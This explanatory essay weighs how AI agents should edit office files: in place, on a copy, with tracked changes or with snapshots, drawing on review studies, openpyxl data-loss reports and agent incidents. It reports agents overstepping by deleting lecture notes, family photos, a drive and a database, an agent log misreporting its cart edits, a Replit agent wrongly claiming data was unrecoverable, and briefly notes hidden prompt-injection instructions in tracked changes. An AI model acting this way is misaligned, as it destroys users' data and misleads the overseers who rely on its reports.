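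A log written by the agent is easier to read than the cells, but it can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that works in a web browser. During one pizza order, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two items.

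### Excel's Show Changes pane

Excel's record of changes is more trustworthy than an agent's account of its own work. According to Microsoft's *Show changes that were made in a workbook*, the Show Changes pane lists who changed what, where and when, along with the cell's previous value. Users can filter the list by sheet or range, and Excel groups edits made at the same time on one card. The pane goes back up to 365 days, up from 60 in an earlier edition of Microsoft's page.

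It doesn't cover everything in that period. Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel* explains what the pane records:

| Shown in the pane | Not shown |
|---|---|
| Changes to cell values and formulas | Formatting |
| Inserted and deleted cells or ranges | Changes to charts, shapes and other objects |
| Moving and sorting | PivotTable operations |
| | Hiding cells or filtering |

The pane is less reliable for the agents whose edits most need checking. Microsoft notes that previous values can be missing for edits made by add-ins or other code, which include edits by Claude and ChatGPT. The pane might show that the region in a row changed, but not that it used to be "N. West". Excel may also clear the pane if an agent working outside Excel replaces the whole file. Editing the file in an old version of Excel can clear it too, as can resetting the pane in Excel for the web. A reset removes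 the list of changes for everyone but doesn't delete the version history.

Excel applies each edit and then records it in Show Changes, without asking anyone to accept or reject it. Even a complete list of changes therefore helps only people who check it, and it is most useful when they already suspect a mistake. Microsoft's example is an overwritten formula, which the user can repair from the previous value.

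### How well do people review AI edits?

*Beyond the Chat* comes closest to testing tracked changes. In its experiment, thirty-five people customised emails for a fictional travel agency, with five minutes for each. They asked a chat assistant based on GPT-4 for help, and its proposed edits appeared in the email with deleted words struck through and new ones in green. Users could accept or dismiss each edit. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to put subtle factual errors into about half of its edits.

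| Per session, on average | Marked edits only | Marked edits with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate edits proposed | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of inaccurate edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

In the session with warnings, the tool flagged edits that added new information and offered web searches to check them. People kept out nearly twice the share of errors that they did without warnings, but they still accepted more than half of the errors. Everyone seems to have done the session without warnings first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

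These people were short of time, and the errors concerned places they didn't know well, such as Madagascar. A lawyer reading a familiar contract would probably do better. But the result shows that any marking system has a limit, because red and green text highlights which words are new, and the reader still has to know or find out whether they are right. The age of the model matters less here than in most AI research because the researchers planted the errors and measured how people responded.

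Each check also took 44 seconds on average, and people made about two checks per session, although they received about six suggestions. At that pace, checking 60 edits in a contract would take 44 minutes, and checking the 120 deleted orders would take almost an hour and a half. Some edits need only a glance, but a reviewer can't know which ones without reading them.

An earlier experiment with the same tool suggests that the main benefit of marked edits is convenience. The 52 people in its data rated edits placed in the document 4.3 out of 5 for ease of use in their text, compared with 3.2 for advice given only in a chat. They also worked faster with the marked edits. Their finished emails were slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Being able to accept edits with a button also makes bad edits easier to accept.

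People may also confirm edits without reading them. *TreeWriter* (2026), a study of a tool for long documents, found that many participants accepted AI suggestions without inspecting them closely, even though they had to confirm each change in a dialog. But one participant said that highlighted changes made it quicker to compare versions.

Sabouri and colleagues compared two spreadsheet agents by having 16 people each use both. One agent made its changes directly and then wrote a summary. The other, PISTA, paused at each important step, explained it and let the user correct it before continuing. The tasks involved formulas and data cleaning, such as removing duplicates.

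Sessions with PISTA revealed an average of 2.12 issues, compared with 1.75 with the direct agent. That count includes problems the tool pointed out, and the researchers don't report the difference as statistically significant. People completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% with the direct agent. They could explain the agent's work in significantly more detail after using PISTA, and they trusted it more. One participant said this meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

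The results don't establish the researchers' conclusion that people need to take part while an agent works and that better review afterwards isn't enough. The finished work was about equally good, and the direct agent provided only a summary, so the experiment didn't test PISTA against a well-marked set of changes.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In the last of their three studies, 12 people judged whether a web agent's answers were right, using either the standard log of its actions or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the new display, people found errors faster, but their judgments were correct about as often. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the standard log. The study is small and doesn't involve document editing, but it is a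 reason not to judge a review screen by its users' confidence.

### Redlining in legal work

The strongest case for tracking changes comes from contracts. When two companies negotiate, their lawyers exchange redlines, which are drafts that show every change since the previous one. Each side reads the marked changes closely and pays less attention to the rest, which it has already reviewed. So if an agent deletes the word "undisputed" without tracking the change, the other side may sign without noticing, or find the deletion later and suspect bad faith.

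Tracked changes also suit agents because agents sometimes change more than the user asked for. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study in which climate scientists accepted or rejected AI revisions, observed this too. A lawyer who asked only for a new payment period can reject a second marked change in the sentence without doing any research. Tracking probably helps more with unrequested changes like this than with the false travel facts in the InkSync experiment.

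Unlike version history, tracking also lets people undo a single edit later. If a colleague notices after a week that the word is missing, they can reject that deletion and keep everything written since, as long as the change is still pending.

Anthropic offers Claude as a tool for summarising the other side's redlines and flagging the ones worth disputing. The summary can help a lawyer decide what to read first, but a lawyer who reads only the summary isn't checking the edits themselves, which is what the redlines are for.

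### What tracking costs and what it misses

Tracked changes make a document harder to read. After several rounds of edits by two people and an agent, a paragraph may contain more deleted text than current text, and people are tempted to press "Accept All" just to see a clean page. Accepting or rejecting the changes removes the marks, so the document loses what Hendrich presents as an audit trail. For this reason, InkSync has a separate audit view that highlights AI text the user accepted earlier.

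Pending deletions can also reveal information. If a company sends a draft with its old price struck through, the recipient can read the old price. Agents read this text too, and Anthropic warns that attackers can hide instructions for Claude in tracked changes.

Some changes leave no mark. Word can track insertions, deletions, moves and many formatting changes, but the docx4java list of trackable changes doesn't include comments, so a comment that disappears during an edit probably leaves no trace. In Google Docs, a program can't suggest deleting a header or a tab, or changing a table column's properties. It has to make these changes directly or leave them out. Word's Track Changes setting covers only edits made in Word. An agent that rewrites the underlying file has to add the tracking labels itself, or the new text will look as if it had always been there.

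Tracking also can't mark text that the agent should have changed but didn't. If the payment clause now allows 45 days and a later clause still charges interest after 30, every tracked change may be correct while the contract contradicts itself. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on this kind of problem, using 1,900 editing tasks. When the models could read the whole document but changed only the targeted section, they averaged about 56% on a measure of whether the document stayed consistent. A method that first mapped which passages depended on each other raised this to 76%. A reviewer who looks only at the marked passages would miss the remaining contradictions.

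## What does working on a copy protect, and what does it cost?

A copy protects whichever file the agent doesn't edit. If the agent works on a duplicate of the sales workbook, the original keeps its orders, comments and version history, and the management workbook still reads the right totals from it, however badly the agent's edits go. The main drawback is that someone may have to combine the two files later if colleagues have changed the original in the meantime. The duplicate may also be missing parts that nobody asked to remove, because agents that write Office files with code can lose them.

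### What stays safe

When an agent works on a copy, the original file remains until someone deletes it, whereas undo ends with the session and platforms eventually delete some old saved versions. If an auditor asks a year later about the 15 missing orders, the original still has them.

The original also helps show whether the agent introduced an error. Anthropic's *XLSX*, a set of written instructions that Claude loads for spreadsheet work, tells Claude never to deliver a workbook whose formulas show errors. If Claude thinks an error was already there, it has to prove this by checking the same cell in the original, because "An error you introduced looks exactly like one you inherited." A user reviewing the agent's work can make the same check.

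All this depends on the agent not writing to the original. Many agents edit Excel files with openpyxl, a free Python library whose *Tutorial* says that its save command overwrites existing files without warning. Nous Research's *Xlsx*, the equivalent instructions for the company's Hermes agent, says that the editing program works in place unless the agent names another output file, and tells the agent to copy the file first if it needs the original. An agent that chooses the wrong filename can therefore overwrite the original. It is safer for the user to make the copy before the agent starts and give the agent access only to that copy.

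A duplicate sheet inside the same workbook is a weaker safeguard than a separate copy of the file. When openpyxl duplicates a sheet, it copies the cells and some of the sheet's settings but not images or charts. The duplicate is also in the file the agent is editing.

A copy can't stop people from using a wrong result, such as a quarterly total that they read from the agent's file.

### What the new file lacks

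Version history belongs to a file, so a workbook that an agent writes with code and the user downloads starts with none. Anyone who wants to know who changed a price last month has to look in the original. If the new file replaces the original as the working file, the team still needs to keep the original for its history.

Whether comments and sharing settings carry over depends on how the user or the agent makes the copy, so it makes sense to check both before passing the file on. The other two co-authors can't see a copy in one person's Downloads folder and may keep working without knowing it exists. A copy saved to a widely shared folder may be open to people who couldn't open the original, which matters if the workbook contains customers' names.

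The links from the management workbook still lead to the original, so once the team adopts the new file, someone has to redirect every link. Saving the new file over the original avoids this, but it also overwrites anything colleagues have added to the original since the copy was made.

Saving copies can soon leave several files that look current. After a few requests, the folder might contain "Sales Q3", "Sales Q3 clean" and "Sales Q3 clean (2)". The most recently modified file may not be the right one, since a colleague may have added an order to the wrong one. Storage is a smaller problem. If the workbook is 2 MB and the agent makes a copy before each of five requests a day, a year of 250 working days adds only 2.5 GB, but also 1,250 files with almost the same name.

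### Two workbooks on Wednesday

Suppose the user copies the sales workbook on Monday and the agent cleans the copy. The user doesn't look at the cleaned copy until Wednesday, while the other two co-authors keep working in the original.

| | Changes since Monday | Rows on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Colleagues have added 40 orders, corrected the quantity in six and deleted two cancelled ones | 4,038 |
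| Copy | The agent has tidied the region names and deleted 120 rows, including 15 real orders | 3,880 |

Neither file is right. If the copy replaces the original, the team loses the 40 new orders and the six corrections, and the two cancelled orders come back. If the team keeps the original, the agent's work is wasted.

To combine them properly, the user needs a third file, the workbook as it was on Monday. Comparing only the two current files would show that an order is in one and missing from the other, but not whether the agent deleted it or a colleague added it. The original no longer holds the Monday state, because a copy protects the original from the agent and not from the co-authors. The user has to find that state in the version history or in a second copy that nobody has edited. The merge then goes like this:

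1. Compare the Monday state with the agent's file to get a list of the agent's changes.
2. Compare the Monday state with the current original to get a list of the colleagues' changes.
3. Apply both lists to the Monday state, and let a person decide wherever both lists change the same order.

Such a conflict might arise if the agent deleted an order as a duplicate while a colleague corrected its quantity from 10 to 12. Software can flag the conflict but can't resolve it. The correction is a good hint that the colleague thinks the order is real, so the user might check the other 119 deletions too.

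After the merge, the user still has to tidy the region names in the 40 new orders and look for duplicates among them. If the agent deleted neither of the cancelled orders, the workbook should end with 3,933 rows. If nobody catches the 15 wrong deletions, it ends with 3,918, which looks just as plausible.

Treating the copy as a trial run is often easier than merging it. The user checks the agent's deletions in the copy, takes the order numbers of the 105 real duplicates, and deletes those orders from the current original. Giving the agent the same request again is less safe, because it may choose different rows the second time. If the job is short, the co-authors can also stop editing until it is finished.

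### Why prose is easier to merge than formulas

A file comparison tool lists the differences between two files. With prose, it matches the paragraphs and marks added and removed words, so the result looks much like tracked changes. It works even if the agent didn't record its edits, so a lawyer who has the contract from before the agent's edit can find the missing "undisputed" by comparing the two versions. Some research tools describe the differences in words. *ECHO* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mentions Diffscriber, which does this for presentation slides so that colleagues with impaired vision can take part in a design review.

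Merging edits to prose is fairly easy. If a colleague has rewritten the second paragraph and the agent has shortened the fifth, the merged document includes both changes. A change in one clause may contradict another, but anyone can check for that by reading the document.

A spreadsheet is harder to line up with its original, because a row's position doesn't reliably identify the order it contains. Once the agent deletes a row, every order below it moves up, and a tool that compares cells by address reports almost all of them as changed. Matching rows by order number avoids this, if the workbook has order numbers. The tool should also compare formulas separately from their results, or it will list one changed tax rate as thousands of differences.

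Edits to the original and the copy can conflict even when they change different cells and the comparison tool reports no conflict. Suppose a colleague replaces the prices in the original with prices before tax, while the agent rewrites the revenue formula in the copy to take tax off. Each workbook is correct on its own, but the merged one takes tax off twice. Nothing on the sheet looks wrong, so a reader would have to follow the calculation to find the mistake.

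### A new file that isn't faithful

When an agent edits a file through code, the result may differ from the original by more than the requested changes. A library such as openpyxl reads the workbook, builds a record of the parts it supports, changes that record, and writes a complete new file from it. Anything not in the record is lost, even on sheets the agent had no reason to touch.

Older accounts of what is lost on saving are partly out of date. openpyxl's *Simple usage*, from an earlier edition of the documentation, warned that saving would lose existing images and charts. The current tutorial warns only about shapes. openpyxl's *Pivot Tables* explains that the library reads pivot tables so that it can preserve them, and its release notes date this ability, along with the ability to read charts, to 2017. Nous Research still tells its agent that saving drops a workbook's charts. This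 warning is probably outdated, since it conflicts with the release notes and with skills.sh (2026), a directory whose spreadsheet instructions for agents list charts among the things openpyxl keeps.

A chart that survives saving can still be damaged. In *Too much information lost when saving workbook*, Helfer complained to the developers that charts in a complex report had changed colour and lost their axis labels. In *Title of existing charts get broken*, Pinnow changed one cell on the first sheet of a workbook and found that a chart on the second sheet had lost its title. The developers may have since fixed both faults. The release notes list several similar repairs, including one in 2019 for charts that changed colour after saving.

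Drop-down lists are a bigger worry for the sales workbook, because they stop people from typing "NW" again. Leah, in *Type of data validation being removed when saving excel file*, found that saving removed lists whose permitted values were on another sheet, which is a common way to set them up, but kept lists whose values were typed in directly. Maurer, in *List-Data-Validation lost from source file*, lost a list just by opening a workbook and saving it without editing it. Another user, in *Possibility for pass-through on non-standard data validation?* on openpyxl's issue tracker, traced the loss to an extension that Excel adds to the file and openpyxl doesn't support.

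The library warns users when it drops some of these extensions. In *UserWarning*, Steve B. (2020) asked why the developers were removing a useful kind of conditional formatting. The maintainer, Charlie Clark, answered that openpyxl can't handle it because it isn't part of the standard file format, and that the warning is a courtesy to let users know they are losing something. But the warning appears in the program's output, so when an agent runs the program, the agent may see it and the user probably won't.

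This is what happens to a workbook when a program opens it with openpyxl and saves it, according to the library's documentation, the agent instructions and the users' reports:

| Part of the workbook | In the new file |
|---|---|
| Formulas | Kept, unless the program loaded only their results |
| Pivot tables | Kept |
| Charts | Kept, but sometimes with altered colours, titles or labels |
| Drop-down lists | Kept if the values are in the rule itself; often lost if they are on another sheet |
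| Conditional formatting | Kept if it is part of the standard format; some newer kinds lost |
| Shapes, text boxes, slicers and form controls | Lost |
| Macros | Lost unless the program asks to keep them |
| Mixed formatting within one cell, such as one red word | Lost unless the program asks to keep it |

The exception for formulas is dangerous. To read a workbook's numbers, a program can load the results in place of the formulas. If it then saves that workbook, it replaces every formula with a fixed number. Anthropic warns Claude that this is permanent. Helfer's report also had all its formulas turned into values, possibly because of this setting.

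Deleting rows can do similar damage. Excel adjusts formulas when someone deletes a row, but Nous Research notes that openpyxl doesn't. Suppose an order moves from row 500 to row 490 after an agent deletes ten rows above it. The formula that multiplies its quantity by its price still refers to row 500, which now holds another order. The company gives its agent a separate program that corrects such references, but the program can't move charts and images or adjust formulas inside conditional formatting.

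Links between workbooks can break too. If an agent saves the management workbook with openpyxl and then recalculates it in LibreOffice, a free office suite, LibreOffice looks for the sales workbook, which is usually missing because the user uploaded only one file. LibreOffice then writes an error in each linked cell and deletes every link. Anthropic has built a check into Claude's recalculation program that stops it from running in this situation unless Claude overrides the check.

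Other libraries lose different things. The pandas library, which agents often use for analysis, writes only values, and skills.sh tells agents never to use it on a workbook that people will keep working in. Protobi advertises that its modified version of the JavaScript library ExcelJS can write existing pivot tables and charts back without corruption, which suggests that the official version couldn't yet do so reliably. In *Working with pivot tables*, on SheetJS's issue tracker, users asked how to avoid losing pivot tables, and the developers pointed them to the paid edition. A text file loses the most, because a tab-delimited file holds only the text and values displayed on the active sheet, as Microsoft's *Excel formatting and features that are not transferred to other file formats* explains.

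Editing a workbook in place through Excel may therefore damage its structure less than having an agent write a copy with code. Anthropic says its Excel add-in preserves formulas, links between cells, and existing formatting. A user can protect both the original file and the workbook's structure by duplicating the workbook in Excel or in the storage service, opening the duplicate, and letting the agent edit it with Excel's own commands. The agent then has no access to the original, and no library has to rebuild the file.

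### Snapshots

A snapshot is a full record of the file's state that the software takes just before the agent's first change. A saved version doesn't always capture that moment. After the snapshot, the agent edits in place, so there is still only one working file and every link leads to it. If the result is bad, the user can restore the snapshot.

In ECHO, a research system from Sichuan University for editing presentations, the user clicks on an object and describes a change. ECHO shows a plan, and after the user confirms it, the software takes a snapshot and edits the file. Its designers first interviewed ten people who often make presentations. Three had seen an AI edit ruin something inside a file (a diagram, an animation trigger and a linked chart) and had to rebuild it from scratch. Interviewees who feared such damage kept AI away from finished work.

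Fu and colleagues tested the snapshots on 11 real presentations, which ranged from five to more than 40 slides and included some with charts, diagrams and layered images. ECHO restyled each entire presentation in a single batch of at least 21 operations. The largest batch had 445 operations according to the paper's text and 533 according to its table. The researchers then triggered undo and compared the MD5 hash of each restored file with that of the original. A hash is a short code calculated from every byte of a file, so changing even one character almost certainly produces a different code. All 11 pairs of hashes matched, which means ECHO had restored the files byte for byte.

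That is a perfect restoration, but the test was easy. The designers ran it themselves and triggered undo straight after one batch, apparently with nobody else editing. Then a program that has stored the old file properly only has to put it back. ECHO also can't yet edit complex animations, so the results provide little evidence about presentations that depend on them.

In a separate experiment, 14 people used ECHO to make a short academic presentation. They approved 81.3% of its plans but still used undo 1.7 times per task on average, mostly because an object was in a slightly different place than they expected. So people need to be able to undo changes even when they approve each plan beforehand.

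When several people edit a file, a snapshot has the same weakness as a saved version, because restoring it also removes whatever colleagues have added since. The snapshot must also be somewhere the agent can't delete it, and the software must keep it long enough for someone to notice the error.

### Checking for other people's changes

Snapshots and copies preserve the old version of a file, but neither stops an agent from overwriting a colleague's new work. This can happen whenever an agent reads a file, works on it for a few minutes and writes the whole file back. If a colleague adds an order to the file in those minutes, the agent's version doesn't contain it, and saving that version deletes the order.

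*Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes a safeguard against this in its software for building agents. The file-editing tool rejects edits to any file that the agent hasn't read in the current conversation. It stores a file's hash when the agent reads the file, and rejects a later edit if the hash has changed. In one example, the agent read a text file at 14:27 and someone changed it at 15:35, so the tool blocked the agent's next edit. The agent doesn't need special instructions for this, because the error message says to read the file again. A separate tool that writes whole files makes a backup automatically, which is a simple kind of snapshot.

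Roman and Roman don't report any tests of these tools. The method has two weak points in a busy workbook. The hash shows that something has changed, but not what, so a colleague's new order at the bottom blocks an edit at the top. If three people are typing all morning, an agent with a five-minute job might have to keep starting again. Someone can also change the file in the brief gap between the check and the save. A storage service can prevent this by doing the check itself and accepting the new file only if the stored file is still the version the agent read.

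The same check helps anyone about to replace an original with an edited copy. On Wednesday, the sales workbook's last-modified time would have shown that the original had changed since Monday and that replacing it would delete somebody's work.

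## When is editing in place a reasonable default?

Editing in place is a reasonable default when few people rely on the file, a mistake would be easy to see, and the platform has a saved version from just before the edit. A private draft in cloud storage usually meets these conditions, but a financial model that feeds other workbooks usually doesn't. Version history can't make up for that, because someone has to notice the damage before they can restore an earlier version.

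The default matters only for requests like "tidy the regions and remove duplicates", where the user hasn't said what should happen to the original.

### The case for editing in place

Someone who opens a report and asks for a shorter introduction wants the change made in that file. A human assistant would make it there, and most people would be annoyed to get a second file back.

Having one current file also avoids confusion. In *From draft to done*, a Microsoft post, Vargas (2026) warns that "version sprawl happens fast" and says direct edits let teams refine "one version instead of passing copies around". *Powering Frontier Transformation with Copilot and agents* (Microsoft, 2026) says AI tools that produce downloaded files add to the sprawl and don't respect an organisation's confidentiality protections. Microsoft sells an in-place editor, so it benefits from this argument. Still, a downloaded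 copy of a salary workbook can easily end up on a laptop that the organisation doesn't control.

Most of an agent's edits are wanted. If an agent damages five files in 100, a user who always works on a copy has to handle 95 unnecessary copies. Other people also keep reading the old version until somebody checks the copy and adopts it. If the user asked the agent to correct a price, the shared file shows the wrong price until then.

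Finally, a user who catches a mistake at once may be able to undo it with one press of Ctrl+Z, whereas a copy adds a few minutes every time. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), the AI consultant CJ Combs recommends treating agents "like interns" and having a way to recover data if they can run destructive commands. On this view, an agent can work on the real file as long as the user can recover the data.

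### Did people get their files back?

Well-documented cases of an office agent overwriting text or figures are hard to find. The best-known incidents involve agents that deleted whole files, and some owners recovered everything.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said on 6 November 2026 that he had asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and gone to lunch, according to IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记*. Claude deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He returned to a message in which Claude admitted the deletion and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox, a cloud storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that he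 was able to restore everything.

Nick Davidov, an entrepreneur, came closer to a permanent loss. According to Mint's *Claude AI nearly erases 15 years of photos*, he asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and let it delete temporary Office files. It also deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. The photos weren't in the trash, the change had already synced to other devices, and he had no separate backup. Apple directed him to an iCloud feature that can restore files up to 30 days after they're deleted. Davidov was relieved that Claude had reported the mistake immediately, since he might otherwise have missed the deadline.

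In *Google's AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive, Issues Groveling Apology*, Landymore describes a user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, who claimed on Reddit that the agent had wiped a whole drive while trying to clear a cache, and who never got the data back.

Reports about Copilot in Office are less clear. Cassiday (2026), in *Word and Co-Pilot Crashing*, reported losing work twice while using Copilot in Word. He retrieved an older version, but Copilot would no longer finish the form he was working on. A Microsoft moderator thought Word had crashed, and suggested keeping AutoSave on and using Copilot on a copy for the time being. kdaugherty1121 (2026), in *Has anyone seen Excel workbooks become corrupt after using M365 Copilot*, reported two occasions when a sales workbook would no longer open after Copilot summarised its data. Nobody replied, so it is unclear whether Copilot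 caused the problem or whether the users recovered their workbooks.

These cases support the claim that cloud storage can reverse even a large accident. But Baude and Davidov both knew about the loss within hours because the agent told them, and an agent can report only the mistakes it detects. Errors that nobody notices, such as 15 missing orders, don't make the news, so the small number of reported overwriting cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare.

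### Someone has to notice the error

Version history keeps the good version, but it doesn't alert anyone that the current one is bad. Laban and colleagues point out that people who delegate work to a model may lack the time or expertise to review what it produces.

Saving a copy doesn't make anyone notice an error either. A user who glances at the copy and saves it over the original still has the error. An in-place edit might get more scrutiny, because co-authors see it too and one of them may remember a missing order. But they may also use the incorrect data before anyone recognises the mistake.

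The objection is stronger for some tasks than others. Office Watch advises Copilot users to start with work they can easily verify, and notes that a financial model with new formulas needs more scrutiny than a reformatted report. Anyone who opens the report can see a heading in the wrong font, but a formula that leaves out one month may go unnoticed for a year.

### Colleagues may use the wrong content first

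Suppose an HR manager asks an agent to simplify the company's leave policy, and the agent changes "four weeks' notice" to "two weeks' notice". The manager restores the old text that afternoon, but an employee who read the changed policy earlier may already have booked a flight. The manager has no easy way to find out who else read it.

The harm can also be financial. IT Brew describes an agent that processes job-completion forms for a cleaning business and decides whether each should update an existing record or create a new one. If it overwrites a good record, the changed timeline could affect payouts. Combs, who helped deploy the agent, added a second agent that holds new records in a temporary buffer. In the same article, Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells software for reversing agents' changes, warns that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

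An agent's mistake in a file it edits in place affects other people only if they use the file before the user corrects it, so for a private draft this risk is close to zero. Offices already accept that people make mistakes in shared files, but a user who asks an agent to simplify a policy may not know which rules it changed, whereas they usually would if they had rewritten it by hand.

### The user may not know that the history is missing

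People often find out what they can restore only after something goes wrong. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's database and told him it couldn't be restored. According to IT Brew, the agent was wrong, and Replit's checkpoints brought the data back.

Someone editing a document on a laptop may be less able to recover earlier work than they expect. According to an answer in Microsoft's *Word progress gone*, Word can't recover lost changes to a local file if there are no backups or automatic recovery files. Cloud storage services that limit saved versions can also delete the one a user needs.

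Software makers can do a lot to reduce this problem by having the application check for a version history before the first edit and take a snapshot if there isn't one. This wouldn't help users notice errors or keep colleagues from relying on them.

### A simple model

These arguments pull in different directions, and a small calculation helps show which of them matter most. It uses six quantities:

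- p is the chance that an edit damages the file.
- h is the chance that someone notices the damage in time.
- R is the cost of restoring the file if they do.
- D is the cost of damage that nobody notices in time.
- E is the cost of other people using the wrong content before anyone corrects it.
- c is the routine cost of making, checking and adopting a copy.

The expected loss from an in-place edit is p[hR + (1 − h)D + E]. Keeping a copy private until the user has checked it removes E, but the user incurs c every time. The expected loss is then c + p[hR + (1 − h)D], where h and R may differ from their values for an in-place edit.

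The figures below are invented. They represent minutes of working time, except for h and the percentages in the last row.

| | In place | Copy, with a better check | Copy, with no better check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cost, c | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of noticing, h | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Cost of restoring, R | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of unnoticed damage, D | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Cost of use by others, E | 50 | 0 | 0 |
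| Average loss per damaged edit, excluding c | 166 | 54.5 | 104 |
| Copy is cheaper if p is above | | 4.5% | 8.1% |

The 4.5% threshold is the five minutes the copy adds divided by the 111.5 minutes it saves whenever an edit goes wrong. If having two files side by side doesn't help the user notice more errors, the saving falls to 62 minutes and the threshold rises to 8.1%.

Benchmark results for two strong models in spring 2026 suggest a large failure in roughly 3% to 7% of demanding edits. That range includes the lower threshold but not the higher one, so the choice depends on whether the user would check a copy more carefully than an in-place edit. The choice matters little near the threshold. If p is 5%, for example, the expected loss is 8.3 minutes for editing in place and 7.7 minutes for saving a copy.

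Version history reduces the time needed to recover from damage (R) but does not make users more likely to notice it (h). If restoring took no time at all, the loss per damaged in-place edit would fall only from 166 minutes to 150. If users instead noticed 90% of the damage, it would fall to 118. To make in-place editing safer, an agent maker should therefore help users notice errors before it works on faster restoring. Without version history, if the user had to spend 400 minutes rebuilding the file, the loss would rise to 470 minutes, and a copy with a better check would be worthwhile whenever p was above 1.2%.

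A snapshot that cuts restoring from 20 minutes to five saves 12 minutes per damaged edit. If p is 5%, the saving averages only 36 seconds per request, so the software should take the snapshot automatically. Tracked changes can do nearly as well as a copy. If reading the marks takes five minutes and raises h to 0.9, rejecting a bad change takes one minute, and E drops to 10, the loss per damaged edit is about 61 minutes.

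The model leaves out several things. It uses the same p for both methods, but an agent that writes the copy with code may damage parts of the file that an edit in Excel would preserve. If that raised p from 5% to 8% for the copy alone, the copy would take 9.4 minutes and editing in place would again take less time. E is also an average, and should be lower if someone notices the error within a minute than after a week. A small firm might reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a mistake it couldn't afford.

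### Five kinds of file

The next figures are also invented, to show how the threshold changes with the file. As before, h is 0.8 for editing in place and 0.9 for saving a copy, and restoring takes five minutes with a copy.

| File | R in place | D | E | c | Copy is cheaper if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private draft in cloud storage | 2 | 30 | 0 | 5 | Never |
| Shared policy | 20 | 500 | 200 | 5 | 1.9% |
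| Financial model with linked files | 60 | 5,000 | 500 | 30 | 2.9% |
| Contract under negotiation, edited without tracking | 20 | 5,000 | 20 | 5 | 0.9% |
| Local file, saved after the edit | 240 | 500 | 0 | 5 | 2.1% |

The agent should edit a private draft in place. Nobody else is reading it, the writer will probably reread it several times, and undo or version history can reverse most accidents. Making a copy causes more trouble than it prevents, even if every edit goes wrong, and the writer may later continue working in the wrong file. Tracked changes are useful if the writer cares about the exact wording, but they clutter a text that is going to change anyway. An automatic snapshot helps if the writer has been typing since the last saved version. If the writer says "try another opening but keep this one", the agent should put the new opening in a copy or below the old one.

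**For a shared policy**, the agent should prepare the new text where readers can't see it. A copy works well because policies change rarely, so there is little to merge. The user can then put the approved text into the original, so old links still lead to the current policy. With ordinary tracked changes, staff may mistake a proposed rule for the current one. Gemini's private suggestions in Google Docs avoid this without a second file, as does Copilot's preview in shared Word documents where it applies. A snapshot lets the user restore the old text quickly but doesn't stop anyone from reading the wrong rule first. An instruction such as "correct the phone number in the live policy now" justifies an in-place edit, since the old number will mislead people until it's replaced.

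For a financial model with linked files, a copy is the better default for any change to the model's structure or to many of its formulas, because it keeps unchecked figures out of the linked workbooks. A snapshot can't do that, and tracked changes aren't available for formulas. In April 2026, Microsoft said it still wanted to improve Copilot's quality and correctness in high-stakes work such as finance spreadsheets and legal documents. Anthropic doesn't recommend its Excel add-in for audit-critical calculations without verification.

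A copy causes more trouble here because colleagues may be changing the model at the same time. For a small, exact request, such as setting the discount rate in one cell to 8%, an in-place edit is usually fine, provided the linked workbooks are supposed to use the new rate. If the user explicitly asks the agent to edit the live model and knows which workbooks depend on it, the agent should edit it in place. The agent may not be able to identify those workbooks for the user, because Excel stores each link in the workbook that reads the figures. If the user doesn't know which workbooks depend on the model, the agent should suggest a copy.

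Tracked changes should be the default for a **contract under negotiation**. A copy protects the old wording, but it doesn't show the lawyer what to check. With the figures in the table, a copy is worthwhile above 0.9% only if the lawyer notices more errors. Otherwise, the threshold is nearly 16%. A snapshot is a useful backup in case the agent removes comments, which tracking may not record. An untracked in-place edit is the worst choice, especially in a long contract. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, Copilot doesn't guarantee word-for-word reproduction of very large inputs and may collapse repeated structures. Many contracts contain several nearly identical schedules.

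A lawyer's instruction is enough reason for the agent to edit an internal draft without tracking, but the other side still expects to see every change in what it receives. Before sending the contract, the lawyer should compare it with the last version the two sides exchanged, because restoring the file afterwards won't change what the other side received.

**A local file without autosave** may have no earlier version to restore once the user saves an in-place edit, so the agent's software should take a snapshot before it starts. Based on the figures in the table, a snapshot that cut restoring time from 240 minutes to five would save 188 minutes per damaged edit, far more than for a cloud file. A copy made with "Save As" before the edit gives the same protection, if the user remembers to make one. In Word, tracked changes also keep the old wording in the file after the user saves it.

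An agent that edits a file through code may write straight to the disk, so the user can't discard the changes by closing without saving. In that case, the agent should save its work under a new name unless the user has told it to replace the original. A user who says "save over the old one" has clearly asked for that, but may think they can still go back to the earlier version. If the agent can't find a backup or a version history, it should say so before it overwrites the file.
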